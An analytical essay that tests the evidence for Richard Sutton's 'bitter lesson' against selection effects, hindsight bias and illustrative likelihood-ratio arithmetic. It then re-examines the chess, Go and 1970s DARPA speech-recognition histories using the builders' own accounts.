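# Selection effects and hindsight in the evidence for Sutton's bitter lesson

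## Sutton's claim and three complaints about its evidence

In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (13 March 2019), Richard Sutton looked back on 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" and "by a large ...". He wrote that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a task into their programs. This works for a while, in his account, but then computing gets cheaper and a simpler technique that can use the extra computing power overtakes what they built.

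Sutton is a computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for that work. In July 2026, he left Keen Technologies to found his own laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

The essay is highly regarded among people who build AI. In a 2026 episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the host Sonya Huang called it "the bible of the field". Even people whose methods lose out in Sutton's account tend to accept it. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) concerns grammar rules and formal logic, the kind of work Sutton warns against, yet it endorses his historical analysis and says the lesson "played out exactly as Sutton described".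 The position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts a milder version, that approaches which scale with computing power "tend to outperform" approaches based on domain knowledge. This is a weaker claim than Sutton's, which includes "ultimately" and "by a large margin", so evidence that is enough to support it may not be enough to support his.

### Search, learning and built-in knowledge

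Sutton names two techniques that can use almost any amount of computation. One is search. A chess program searches by playing out its possible moves and the moves that could follow, scoring the positions it reaches, and picking the move that leads to the best result it can force. On a faster computer, it can examine more positions and look further ahead.

The other is learning, in which a program adjusts itself using data or experience. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and, after each one, correct its estimate of how likely a position is to end in a win. A faster computer lets it play more games and make better estimates. *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, an article in The Decoder, reports Sutton's later account that search and learning share a loop of variation, evaluation and selective retention, in which a program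 produces options, tests them and keeps the ones that work.

A general method is a technique that is not specific to a single task and that improves as computation grows. The look-ahead procedure that plays chess will also play draughts once someone changes the rules it works from. A system built with a general method may still be narrow. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* gives the example of protein folding (working out a protein's shape), where designers need to know less about proteins as scaling continues, but the system still does better if it works only on proteins.

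Built-in knowledge is what designers know about a task and write into the system by hand. The science writer Michael Nielsen, in his notes on Sutton's essay, gives an example from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion. A rook is strong on a file with no pawns in its way. Deep Blue's builders also gave a rook about half the credit for an open file if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the file. That rule had to come from someone who understood chess, and it is useless in Go. Deep Blue judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of the game.

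The border between the two is less clear than these examples suggest. Modern image-recognition networks use convolution, applying the same small pattern detector at every point of a picture so that they can recognize a cat wherever it appears. Sutton treats convolution as one of the few assumptions that such networks still need. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply published six days after the essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) counts it as human design, along with the choice of network and the labels on the training images. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human knowledge, since the intellectual work has only moved to another place. If he is right, the same success can be counted as evidence for either side, depending on who classifies it.

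The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that the essay advises looking for techniques that make effective use of computation as it grows. He rejects the common reading that it advises spending as much on computing as possible. Sutton told an interviewer, in IBM's *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat*, that more computing power helps but is not the central ingredient of intelligence.

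### The history and the mechanism

The essay rests on four historical observations, which Sutton numbers:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher personally.
3. In the long run it levels off, and even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

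The second observation includes the word "always", so a single project that gained nothing from expert knowledge would contradict it. The fourth includes the word "eventually" but no date.

Sutton supports his observations with four cases. In chess, the methods that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed the many researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Researchers first put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, but that effort "proved irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale and let programs learn by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Entrants that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, which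 are statistical models that treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each producing certain sounds with certain probabilities. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge. In computer vision, early researchers looked for edges, simple solid shapes or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image), but neural networks that assume very little about images have since replaced these methods.

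Sutton's account covers each field in a paragraph or less. Nielsen disputes the chess story, calling Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge.

Sutton also offers a cause. He argues that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially, which is a broader version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose the price halves every two years. By the end of a three-year project, the same money buys a little less than three times as much computation, so a team might reasonably treat its computing power as fixed and look for gains from its own expertise. After ten years the money buys 32 times as much, and after twenty about a thousand times. A method that can use the extra computation will have improved enormously by then without any new ideas, while a hand-written rule about chess will be no more useful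 than it was at the start.

Sutton grants that building in human knowledge and relying on computation "need not run counter to each other", but he thinks that in practice they tend to. Time spent on one is not spent on the other, researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in, and expert rules complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

### Three complaints

One complaint is that Sutton chose his cases knowing how they had turned out. He introduces them as some of the most prominent of "many examples of AI researchers' belated learning of this bitter lesson", so a field could make the list only if its history fit the lesson. This is called selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because of how they turned out and then using them as evidence for why things turn out that way.

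The four fields may also be alike in ways that favour Sutton's conclusion. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) objects that they all have an objective that is easy to quantify, such as winning a game of chess, whereas most organisations struggle to say what they want in terms a machine could score. Search and learning need a score to work with, so examples drawn only from fields that have a good one will make these methods look more widely effective than they are.

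Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was, makes the trouble worse. A post by Lydia Nottingham in *the bitter lesson six years on* includes the remark that the lesson "only becomes legible in hindsight", when one paper makes a decade of handcrafted work obsolete. Sutton, looking back, called the handcrafted work a "colossal waste" of researchers' time. Whether a sensible person could have known that in 1975 or 1990 is a separate question. Nielsen guesses, without evidence by his own account, that a program built in 1997 on the principles of AlphaZero, the later system that taught itself chess from the rules alone, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. If so, the researchers who put chess knowledge into their programs in the 1990s chose well for their time. Sutton did not come to his view after the results were in. In Patel, *Richard Sutton*,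 an interview from September 2025, he recalled that he had always been "hoping or rooting for the simple basic principles", at a time when the field called search and learning "weak methods" because they did without expert knowledge. But he was describing a hope rather than a forecast, and a recollection decades later is poor evidence of either.

The next complaint concerns survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that survived some process of elimination while overlooking those that did not. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) classes it as a form of selection bias and traces the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied damage to wartime aircraft in 1943. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) gives the example of software start-ups. Someone who studies only those still in business will find that they tend to have technically skilled founders,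 plenty of venture capital and good connections, and may conclude that these things bring success. But the data leave out the many start-ups that had all three and failed.

A large computing budget could be like venture capital in that example. Sutton's essay includes no failed scaling bets, meaning projects that relied on much more computation, data or model size than before and then disappointed. Without knowing about the failures, nobody can say how often such bets succeed.

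Sutton's examples also omit engineered systems that have lasted. Nielsen points out that people build operating systems and pocket calculators with the old methods of explicit rules and human understanding rather than with deep learning. He thinks that excluding calculators because they aren't AI defines the problem away, since it reserves the name AI for tasks on which the old methods struggle. Some boundary is reasonable, because Sutton was writing about AI research and not software at large, but it would be unreasonable to move a task outside the boundary because rules turned out to work on it.

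Nielsen asks whether "ultimately" in Sutton's claim means five years, 20, or 100. If the claim has no date, a defender can reply "not yet" whenever an engineered system still leads its field, so it is hard to say what observation would count against the claim.

All three complaints mainly concern the history. Someone could accept all of them and still believe that cheaper computation helps methods that can use more of it. Brooks challenged this mechanism in 2019, objecting that Moore's law was slowing. He cited computer architects who put the doubling time for computation on a single chip at 20 years, up from one. Nielsen also expected a gradual slowdown, but guessed that computation per unit of cost might still grow by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades.

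Even if the price of computation keeps falling, this mechanism supports a weaker conclusion than Sutton's. It implies that general methods will improve, but not that they will overtake the engineered alternative on any particular task. That depends on how much each extra unit of computation improves performance on the task, and on whether the engineered system has stopped improving. Cheaper computing also helps engineered systems, and a hybrid that combines built-in knowledge with large-scale search or learning could in principle have the benefits of both.

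Sutton's case against hybrids rests almost entirely on the historical record. He told Patel that one could always start with human knowledge and then add the scalable methods, and that there is "never any reason why that has to be bad". In practice, he said, it has always turned out badly, perhaps because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach, though he said he was speculating about the reason. Later in the same conversation he called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", one that need not hold for the next 70 years. Such an observation is only as reliable as its sample, and the essay's sample is four fields that Sutton chose himself.

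## What four chosen successes can prove

How much four wins prove depends on how they were chosen. For example, here are two views of the history of AI, with invented numbers. On the 90% view, general methods eventually win in 90% of domains (tasks such as chess or speech recognition). On the 50% view, they win in half. Four wins are possible on either view, so the question is how far they should move someone from one to the other.

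Statisticians answer this with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence on one view divided by the chance of seeing it on the other. Suppose someone picks four domains at random and finds that general methods won in all four. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, on the 90% view and about 6% on the 50% view. The ratio is roughly 10.5 to 1, so a reader who began undecided between the two should end up about 91% confident in the 90% view.

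Suppose instead that someone takes a list of 20 domains, looks up who won each, and writes down four that general methods won. This is possible whenever the list contains at least four such wins, which is practically certain on the 90% view and has a 99.9% chance on the 50% view. The likelihood ratio is about 1 to 1, so the four wins give an undecided reader almost no reason to favor either view.

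Sutton's choice was probably somewhere in between. A writer looking for instructive examples doesn't work through a complete list, and wins come to mind more easily than losses. Suppose a win is five times as likely to get picked as a loss. Each pick is then a win 98% of the time on the 90% view and 83% of the time on the 50% view, so four wins in a row favor the 90% view by a ratio of about 1.9. The undecided reader moves to about 66%. How the cases were picked matters more than how many there are, since it would take 15 wins picked with this preference to match the evidence from four drawn at random.

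If a list of wins covers most of the domains that exist, its length is still evidence even when the writer left out every loss. Fifteen wins out of 20 domains would give a ratio of about 48, because on the 50% view there would rarely be 15 wins to find. Sutton's "many examples" of the lesson might be evidence of this kind, but he didn't say how many there were, or out of how many domains.

The calculation also treats the four cases as independent, which is generous. Deep learning won in both speech and vision, and Sutton presents Go as a repeat of chess 20 years later. If the four cases count as only two independent ones, the ratio falls from 10.5 to 3.2, even if the cases were drawn at random.

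### Knowing who won

The argument so far assumes that we can identify wins correctly. Misclassifying even one case can greatly change the result. If four randomly drawn domains contain three wins and a loss, the ratio is about 1.2. Deep Blue is a borderline case, since Sutton counts it as a victory for search and Nielsen counts it as a hybrid. People who know that search and learning later dominated computer chess may find Sutton's description more natural than they would have in 1997.

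The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on this kind of distortion in the 1970s. A medical journal reprinted his 1975 paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In the first experiment, students in Israel read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented one of four possible endings as true, so most of them received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

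Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff could make 24 such comparisons across his four events, and in all 24 the students who had read an ending rated it as more likely. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points. The effect was proportionally greatest for endings that had seemed unlikely to begin with.

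The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to the account, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this statement 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

Fischhoff granted that some of this could be reasonable. If a type of event recurs, learning how one instance ended is evidence about the type, and the same is true of learning that general methods won at Go. He designed his next two experiments to isolate the mistake. In one, students read an ending and then had to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the other, students who knew the ending had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who didn't, and they overshot by 8.7 points.

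The guessing experiment is the closest to what Sutton does when he calls the handcrafted work a waste of researchers' time, because he is judging what other people should have seen before the result was known. Another of Fischhoff's studies bears on Sutton's memory of having always rooted for simple principles. People made predictions about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, then tried to recall their predictions weeks or months later. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

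Later research mostly supports the effect, but it looks smaller and less dependable than the 1975 paper might suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39, where *d* is the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. This means that the average person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of the people who don't know it would. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) analyzed 122 studies and also found a small overall effect, of similar size once converted to the same scale, which varied with how familiar people were with the task. Sutton knows AI far better than the students knew Nepal, so the students' results may not carry over to him.

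Direct replications of Fischhoff's work have produced mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the ending, with 890 participants, and found a *d* of 0.60. They also repeated a 1977 study about the results of scientific experiments, with 608 participants, and found a *d* of 0.40. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered replication of the first experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, records another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but its design is so similar to Seda's that both reports may come from a single project.

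These experiments used short stories about wars and patients, and none of them tested how people write the history of a science. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), lists historical analysis and patent evaluation among the activities the bias affects. Patent evaluators must decide whether an invention was obvious before anyone had made it, which is close to asking whether a chess researcher in 1985 should have foreseen Deep Blue. According to the review, warning people about the bias has no noticeable effect, but helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* provides some evidence that reconstruction helps. Its participants rated the actual outcome 58.9% likely with hindsight, and 49.2% likely when they then answered as if they did not know it.

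I expect hindsight to distort the history of AI more by changing which facts seem relevant than by adding ten points to an outcome's judged probability. Fischhoff quotes R. H. Tawney, who complained of historians "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and its builders also wrote thousands of hand-made features. A writer who knows that AlphaZero later won without such features will naturally put the search speed in the first sentence and may leave the features out.

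### The ideas that research throws away

Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at Oxford, criticized Sutton's reading of the history on different grounds in 2019. Sutton points to the many abandoned attempts to build human knowledge into machines. Whiteson replied that research always involves abandoned attempts, because researchers try many ideas and discard the 99% that fail. He added that the surviving 1% is human knowledge too, and that modern systems depend on it as much as on computation.

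Another invented example shows why a trail of failed ideas means little by itself. Suppose researchers try 900 ideas that build in knowledge and 100 ideas for making better use of computation, and 99% of each kind fail. That leaves 891 failed knowledge ideas and 99 failed computation ideas. A historian who looked only at the failures would find nine knowledge ideas for every computation idea, even though both kinds fail at the same rate.

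I don't think this fully answers Sutton, because he isn't mainly talking about ideas that never worked. In his account built-in knowledge always helps at first, and SIFT features were good enough to be worth replacing. What needs explaining is why ideas that once led a field lost their lead to more general ones. Sutton also describes a direction of travel in speech recognition, where each generation of systems relied less on human knowledge and more on computation than the one before. If generality had nothing to do with survival, there would be no particular reason for a steady drift towards it. (The drift might of course look less steady in fields that Sutton didn't pick.)

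Whiteson's point about the surviving 1% is harder to dismiss. Sutton thinks designers should build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", meaning procedures for discovering things rather than the things people have already discovered. Sutton and Brooks disagree about whether convolution is such a procedure or a piece of human knowledge. Anyone who counts it as knowledge will see modern computer vision as a win for a hybrid, and reclassifying that one case out of four lowers the ratio from 10.5 to 1.2.

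### Whether the four problems were already famous

A defender of Sutton can reply that he didn't need to search for successes. Chess, Go, speech and vision were some of the best-known problems in AI, so anyone writing a short history would have mentioned them however they had turned out. If he chose the cases for their fame, and their fame didn't depend on the result, the sample is nearly as good as a random one.

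Sutton's account gives this some support, since it describes a great deal of work on speech, Go and chess before general methods won. But Sutton uses "prominent" in the essay to describe examples of the lesson, so they are prominent among the wins.

The defence also depends on how many other problems were equally famous. Suppose, as the worst case for Sutton, that he would have written the same essay whenever at least four of the famous problems had gone to general methods. The invented 90% and 50% views then give these figures:

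| Famous problems | Chance of at least four wins, 90% view | Chance of at least four wins, 50% view | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 6% | 10.5 |
| 5 | 92% | 19% | 4.9 |
| 6 | 98% | 34% | 2.9 |
| 8 | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 99.9% | 1.0 |

Sutton knew the results when he chose his four examples, which matters because he had other problems to choose from. Machine translation, theorem proving, medical diagnosis, household robots and common-sense reasoning all have a fair claim to be on the list. Including them might well help his case, since neural networks now dominate machine translation, but it would also mean deciding what to do with problems that still have no clear winner.

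The problems must also have been famous before the results came in, but sometimes a result makes a problem famous. A machine beating a world champion gets into newspapers that never covered the years of work on the problem. A list of famous AI problems written in 2019 will therefore lean towards wins, much like the fivefold preference in the earlier example. Problems can also become famous because nobody can solve them, which has the opposite effect, and I can't say which effect is stronger. To avoid both, one could take a list written before the outcomes were known, such as the topics of a 1980 conference, and follow up every item. Speech recognition would probably be on such a list because of DARPA's competition in the 1970s, but one case is too few to be a sample.

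I think even an old list would have a more serious bias. A task tends to become a famous AI problem because explicit rules do badly on it. Nielsen contrasts this with integer factorization, which means finding the whole numbers that multiply together to make a given larger one. He says better algorithms, which came from human understanding, have brought far more progress there than Moore's law has. Few people would think of factorization as an AI problem. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says standard deep learning is nearly hopeless on some problems in lattice field theory (a way of doing particle physics on a grid of points) unless one builds in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende, then at the AI company DeepMind, agreed and suggested that the lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain "is weak or hard to express mathematically".

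Chess strategy, the look of a good Go position, the sound of a vowel and the appearance of a cat all fit Rezende's description. So even if choosing the four cases by fame introduced no bias, they support a conclusion only about tasks where experts find it hard to write down what they know. That is a large and important class of tasks, but Sutton states his lesson for AI research in general.

### Whether falling costs can stand alone

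The other defence gives up on the sample and rests on the falling price of computation, which doesn't depend on the examples Sutton chose.

This is true, but the confidence then comes from the falling price of computation, not from the history. Suppose someone concludes from that falling price, before looking at any history, that the 90% view is three times as likely as the 50% view. Four wins picked because they were wins leave the odds at three to one, so they illustrate the mechanism without adding evidence.

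It isn't clear that the mechanism favours the 90% view over the 50% view. To do so, it has to predict that general methods will win in most domains, and someone who holds the 50% view can accept every figure about Moore's law and still expect cheaper computation to be decisive half the time. Computation became cheaper for people factorizing integers too, and by Nielsen's account human insight still contributed more. The price of computation fell for everyone, so it can't by itself explain why general methods won in some fields and human insight mattered more in others.

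Hindsight can affect explanations as well as probability estimates. In Fischhoff's third experiment, students who had read an ending offered more reasons for their answers than students who hadn't. People outside AI had been measuring the falling price of computation for decades, so Sutton didn't invent that trend after the fact. But he already knew the results when he called it the "ultimate reason" for the four wins, ahead of better algorithms or larger collections of data.

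## The four success stories checked against the record

Sutton's four cases lose most of their weight as evidence if one of them is reclassified, so it matters whether each happened as he describes. The people who built the chess and speech machines wrote detailed accounts of them well before AlphaZero and the rise of deep learning.

### Chess

Sutton credits "massive, deep search" with beating Kasparov, and the search was certainly massive. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine they designed averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match, and came close to the familiar figure of 200 million in quiet positions. In three minutes, it could look about 12 plies ahead along every line of play (a ply is one move by one player).

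Chess programs had also been moving in this direction for two decades. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, traces the approach to Chess 4.5, a program of the late 1970s, which suggested that hardware speed might get further than earlier programs' attempts to imitate human thinking. The top programs of the following years ran on special-purpose chess machines or supercomputers. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, written at the time of the match, examined Deep Blue's evolution and concluded that its creators had "always gone to extraordinary lengths" to exploit speed. Sutton therefore didn't invent the search story after the fact.

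But the designers drew a different lesson from the years before 1997. In 1984, the program Cray Blitz lost 4–0 to David Levy, a player of about the same strength, because Levy knew how to exploit the usual weaknesses of computers. In 1996, the first version of Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, but Kasparov then worked out where it was weak and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough, and his top priority for the new chip was to fit in as much chess knowledge as possible. In the slides for a talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, he wrote that "chip speed is secondary" and set the goal of encoding every evaluation term found in chess books.

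Between the two matches, the team more than doubled the number of chips and raised the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Campbell and colleagues judged that the search was already good enough and spent "the vast majority" of their time on the evaluation function, which scores positions. They left the code that divided the search among processors largely untouched, although they estimated its efficiency at only about 8% to 12%. Hsu thought that more software work could have made the machine two to four times faster. The team was trying to win a match and believed that time spent on chess knowledge would help more than time spent on speed.

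The rule about rooks and pawns that Nielsen quotes is an example of what they were adding. It comes from a table that the chip consulted for each file of the board. The table took into account whether an enemy pawn stood on the file, what protected that pawn, how many rooks were free to use the file, and how close the file was to the center. It also gave a bonus for files near the enemy king, which the chip reduced as pieces left the board. According to Campbell and colleagues, the half-credit for a rook behind a pawn that could capture was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. The designers created and tuned most of the features and their weights by hand.

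Deep Blue used human knowledge in other ways too. Four grandmasters, led by Joel Benjamin, wrote a book of about 4,000 opening positions. In positions outside the book, the machine gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen in a database of 700,000 grandmaster games.

The search also depended on ideas about chess. If a program stops looking ahead in the middle of an exchange of pieces, it may count a captured queen and miss the recapture. Quiescence search avoids this by following the captures until one side runs out of them or prefers to stop. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one that looked four plies deeper without it. Four extra plies can multiply the number of positions examined by a thousand, whereas quiescence search usually multiplies it by two to four. Deep Blue also followed forcing sequences, in which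 one side has few sensible replies, to a depth of about 40 plies. To do this, its designers gave up about two plies of depth everywhere else.

Nobody can say how much of Deep Blue's 1997 victory came from speed and how much from knowledge, because the team improved both at once. Deep Blue scored two points out of six in 1996 and three and a half in 1997, a difference too small to divide between causes. Smaller versions of the machine scored two and a half points from six warm-up games against three grandmasters before the first match, and three from four against two other grandmasters before the second. These results don't separate the two causes either. Campbell and colleagues describe the search capacity, the selective search and the complex evaluation function as "all critical".

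Sutton's description also depends on what he compares Deep Blue with. Deep Blue looks like brute force next to the programs of the 1960s, which tried to think like a human player, but like a large collection of human rules next to a program that learned chess for itself. AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022), an article built on an interview with Campbell, says that Deep Blue "relied mainly on a programmed understanding of chess", which is nearly the opposite of Sutton's description. It also credits the victory to "sheer computing power", and both phrases fit parts of the machine.

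Deep Blue was not general either. Each chip generated moves with an eight-by-eight array of circuits, one for each square of the board, wired to match the way the pieces move. Campbell told AI Business that after even a small change to the rules his team would have had to go "back to the drawing board". The look-ahead procedure would have carried over to another game, but the hardware and the 8,000 features would not.

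AlphaZero (2017) fits Sutton's claim much better than Deep Blue does. It learned chess by self-play from the rules alone, and essentially the same program learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Sutton alludes to this kind of learning in chess and acknowledges that learning played little part in 1997. If AlphaZero is the real breakthrough, chess is still a win for general methods, but the win came 20 years later than the essay says. The researchers who worked on chess knowledge would also look far less foolish, since that knowledge helped to beat Kasparov.

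### Go

The number of possible positions in Go grows too quickly for Deep Blue's approach. After each player has made one move, there are 400 possible positions in chess and close to 130,000 in Go. Writing a rule to judge who is ahead in an unfinished game of Go is also very hard. The early researchers therefore relied on human knowledge to keep the search small, the effort that Sutton dismisses.

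Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search that worked in Go, doesn't need a hand-written formula for scoring positions. From a given position, the program plays the game to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. It then devotes more of its playouts to the moves that have done well so far. More computing power allows more playouts, which give better estimates. This supports Sutton, because the technique contains almost nothing about Go beyond the rules.

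Tree search alone did not defeat the best human players, however. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined tree search with neural networks that had learned which moves were worth examining and which side was likely to win. David Silver of the AlphaGo team explained in a video cited by AI Business that AlphaGo did not consider every possible move, and used deep learning to focus on the best positions. Earlier researchers had also wanted to reduce the search by knowing which moves to ignore, but they had tried to write that knowledge down, while DeepMind got it by training.

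AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Human knowledge of Go therefore helped it beat Lee Sedol, although that knowledge entered as examples rather than rules. Knowledge learned from human examples doesn't clearly fit on either side of Sutton's contrast between built-in knowledge and learning.

DeepMind then removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone and beat AlphaGo, and AlphaZero later beat AlphaGo Zero. This is the best evidence in the essay because one laboratory took human input out of its programs for a single game and got stronger programs. The results show that a program could become stronger than AlphaGo without human games, but not that those games were holding AlphaGo back, since DeepMind also changed the design of the networks between versions.

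Go is a clear win for general methods, but it is also unusually well suited to them. A computer can play millions of games at almost no cost beyond electricity and hardware, and the rules determine exactly who won each one.

### Speech recognition

In Sutton's account, statistical methods based on hidden Markov models won DARPA's speech recognition competition in the 1970s, and they "did much more computation" than the methods built on human knowledge.

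The competition was a research programme that ran from 1971 to 1976. A study group under the AI pioneer Allen Newell set the targets. A system had to understand connected speech, in which the speaker doesn't pause between words, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and use no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. The group allowed an artificial grammar and a narrow task, such as asking for documents from a database. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University built four of the systems. The team described them in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* soon after the programme ended.

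Hearsay-I, which the team demonstrated in 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning. One module would propose a word, and the others would check it against the information they held. In a spoken chess game, for instance, the module for meaning used the position on the board to reject moves that made no sense. The system always extended whichever partial sentence looked most promising. Over a range of tasks, it got 45% of words and 69% of sentences wrong. On the chess task, for which the team had trained it carefully, the figures were 7% and 21%.

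Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974, replaced the separate modules with a single network. Each state in the network stands for a point in the pronunciation of a word, and each path through the network is an allowed way of saying an allowed sentence. The program hears only the sounds and must find the path that most probably produced them. Baker (1975), in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, gives a rule that does this one time step at a time:

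score(*t*, *j*) = the largest value, over all earlier states *i*, of score(*t* − 1, *i*) × P(*j* follows *i*) × P(sound at *t*, given *i* and *j*)

The score of a state is the probability of the best path that ends there. The middle term is a transition probability, the chance of moving from one state to the next, estimated before the program considers the sound.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program can reach the start of the word "Bob" from either "till" or "tell". The best path ending in "till" has a score of 0.02, and the best path ending in "tell" has a score of 0.01, because the vowel sounded slightly more like "till". "Bob" follows "till" 10% of the time and "tell" 50% of the time, and the next sound matches "Bob" with a probability of 0.3 in both cases. The path through "till" now scores 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0006, and the path through "tell" scores 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0015,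 so "tell" moves ahead. Without the transition probabilities, the scores would be 0.006 and 0.003, and "till" would stay ahead.

Because Dragon kept a score for every state, it effectively considered every sentence in the grammar and every pronunciation of each one, which took a lot of computation. Reddy reports that Dragon was five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I but more accurate, getting 51% of sentences wrong compared with Hearsay-I's 69%. Baker reports that Dragon got 83% of words correct. Sutton's sentence would be right if it described only this comparison, in which a Markov model that did much more computing beat a system of expert modules. But Dragon also used plenty of built-in knowledge. Its network came from a pronunciation dictionary and grammars that people had written, for vocabularies of 24 to 194 words.

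The 1976 winner was Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre and Reddy designed after studying what had made Dragon and Hearsay-I work. They kept Dragon's idea of a single network. People supplied the grammar, a diagram of the possible pronunciations of each word, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. A compiler took 13 hours on a PDP-10 computer to turn these into a network of 15,000 nodes. When someone spoke, Harpy matched the sounds against the network using beam search, which found the best path so far at each step and dropped every path that had fallen too far behind. Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

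Harpy did not use Dragon's transition probabilities. Reddy says this explicitly and adds that the systems after Dragon did not use the Markov model. Harpy added up how well each sound matched its place on the path, using sound templates adjusted to each speaker.

Hearsay-II, the fourth Carnegie Mellon system, extended the modular design of Hearsay-I. Independent programs posted their guesses about syllables, words and phrases on a shared "blackboard", where other programs could build on them or find them inconsistent. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues compare the final results with those of two other entrants, Bolt Beranek and Newman's HWIM and a system from SDC. The computation column gives millions of instructions per second of speech, and the choice column gives the average number of words the grammar allowed at each point.

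| System | Sentences misunderstood | Computation | Choice of next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target set in 1971 | under 10% | about 300 | – |
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% (simpler grammar), 26% (harder grammar) | 85 | 33, 46 |
| SDC | 76% | 92 | 105 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 | 196 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the targets. HWIM and the SDC system faced harder grammars, so their error rates are weak evidence about whose method was better. But Harpy and Hearsay-II ran on the same task and the same test data, and Harpy was both more accurate and about three times as fast. Harpy's figure of 28 leaves out the 13 hours of compiling, which the team had to do only once per task. Harpy therefore won DARPA's competition with the least computation of the four systems and without the statistics that Sutton credits.

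Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, thought that Harpy was more accurate than their own system for three main reasons. Its compiled network was so efficient that it could search a larger share of the possibilities, which made it less likely to discard the right answer early. It had better rules for how words run together. Its builders had also tested and tuned it much more, partly because each test run took little computing. Sutton could count the wider search as support for his lesson, but the rules are built-in knowledge, and the tuning was ordinary engineering. Harpy combined search with built-in knowledge, much as Deep Blue did 21 years later.

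Reddy counted the programme among the rare cases in AI where extra knowledge had demonstrably made a system faster as well as more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the bitter lesson. This happened because a grammar that rules out most word sequences leaves the program fewer paths to search and fewer ways to make a mistake. When Erman and colleagues varied Hearsay-II's vocabulary and the strictness of its grammar, its error rate ranged from 5.9% to 20.6%, and the slowest setting took 3.4 times as long as the fastest.

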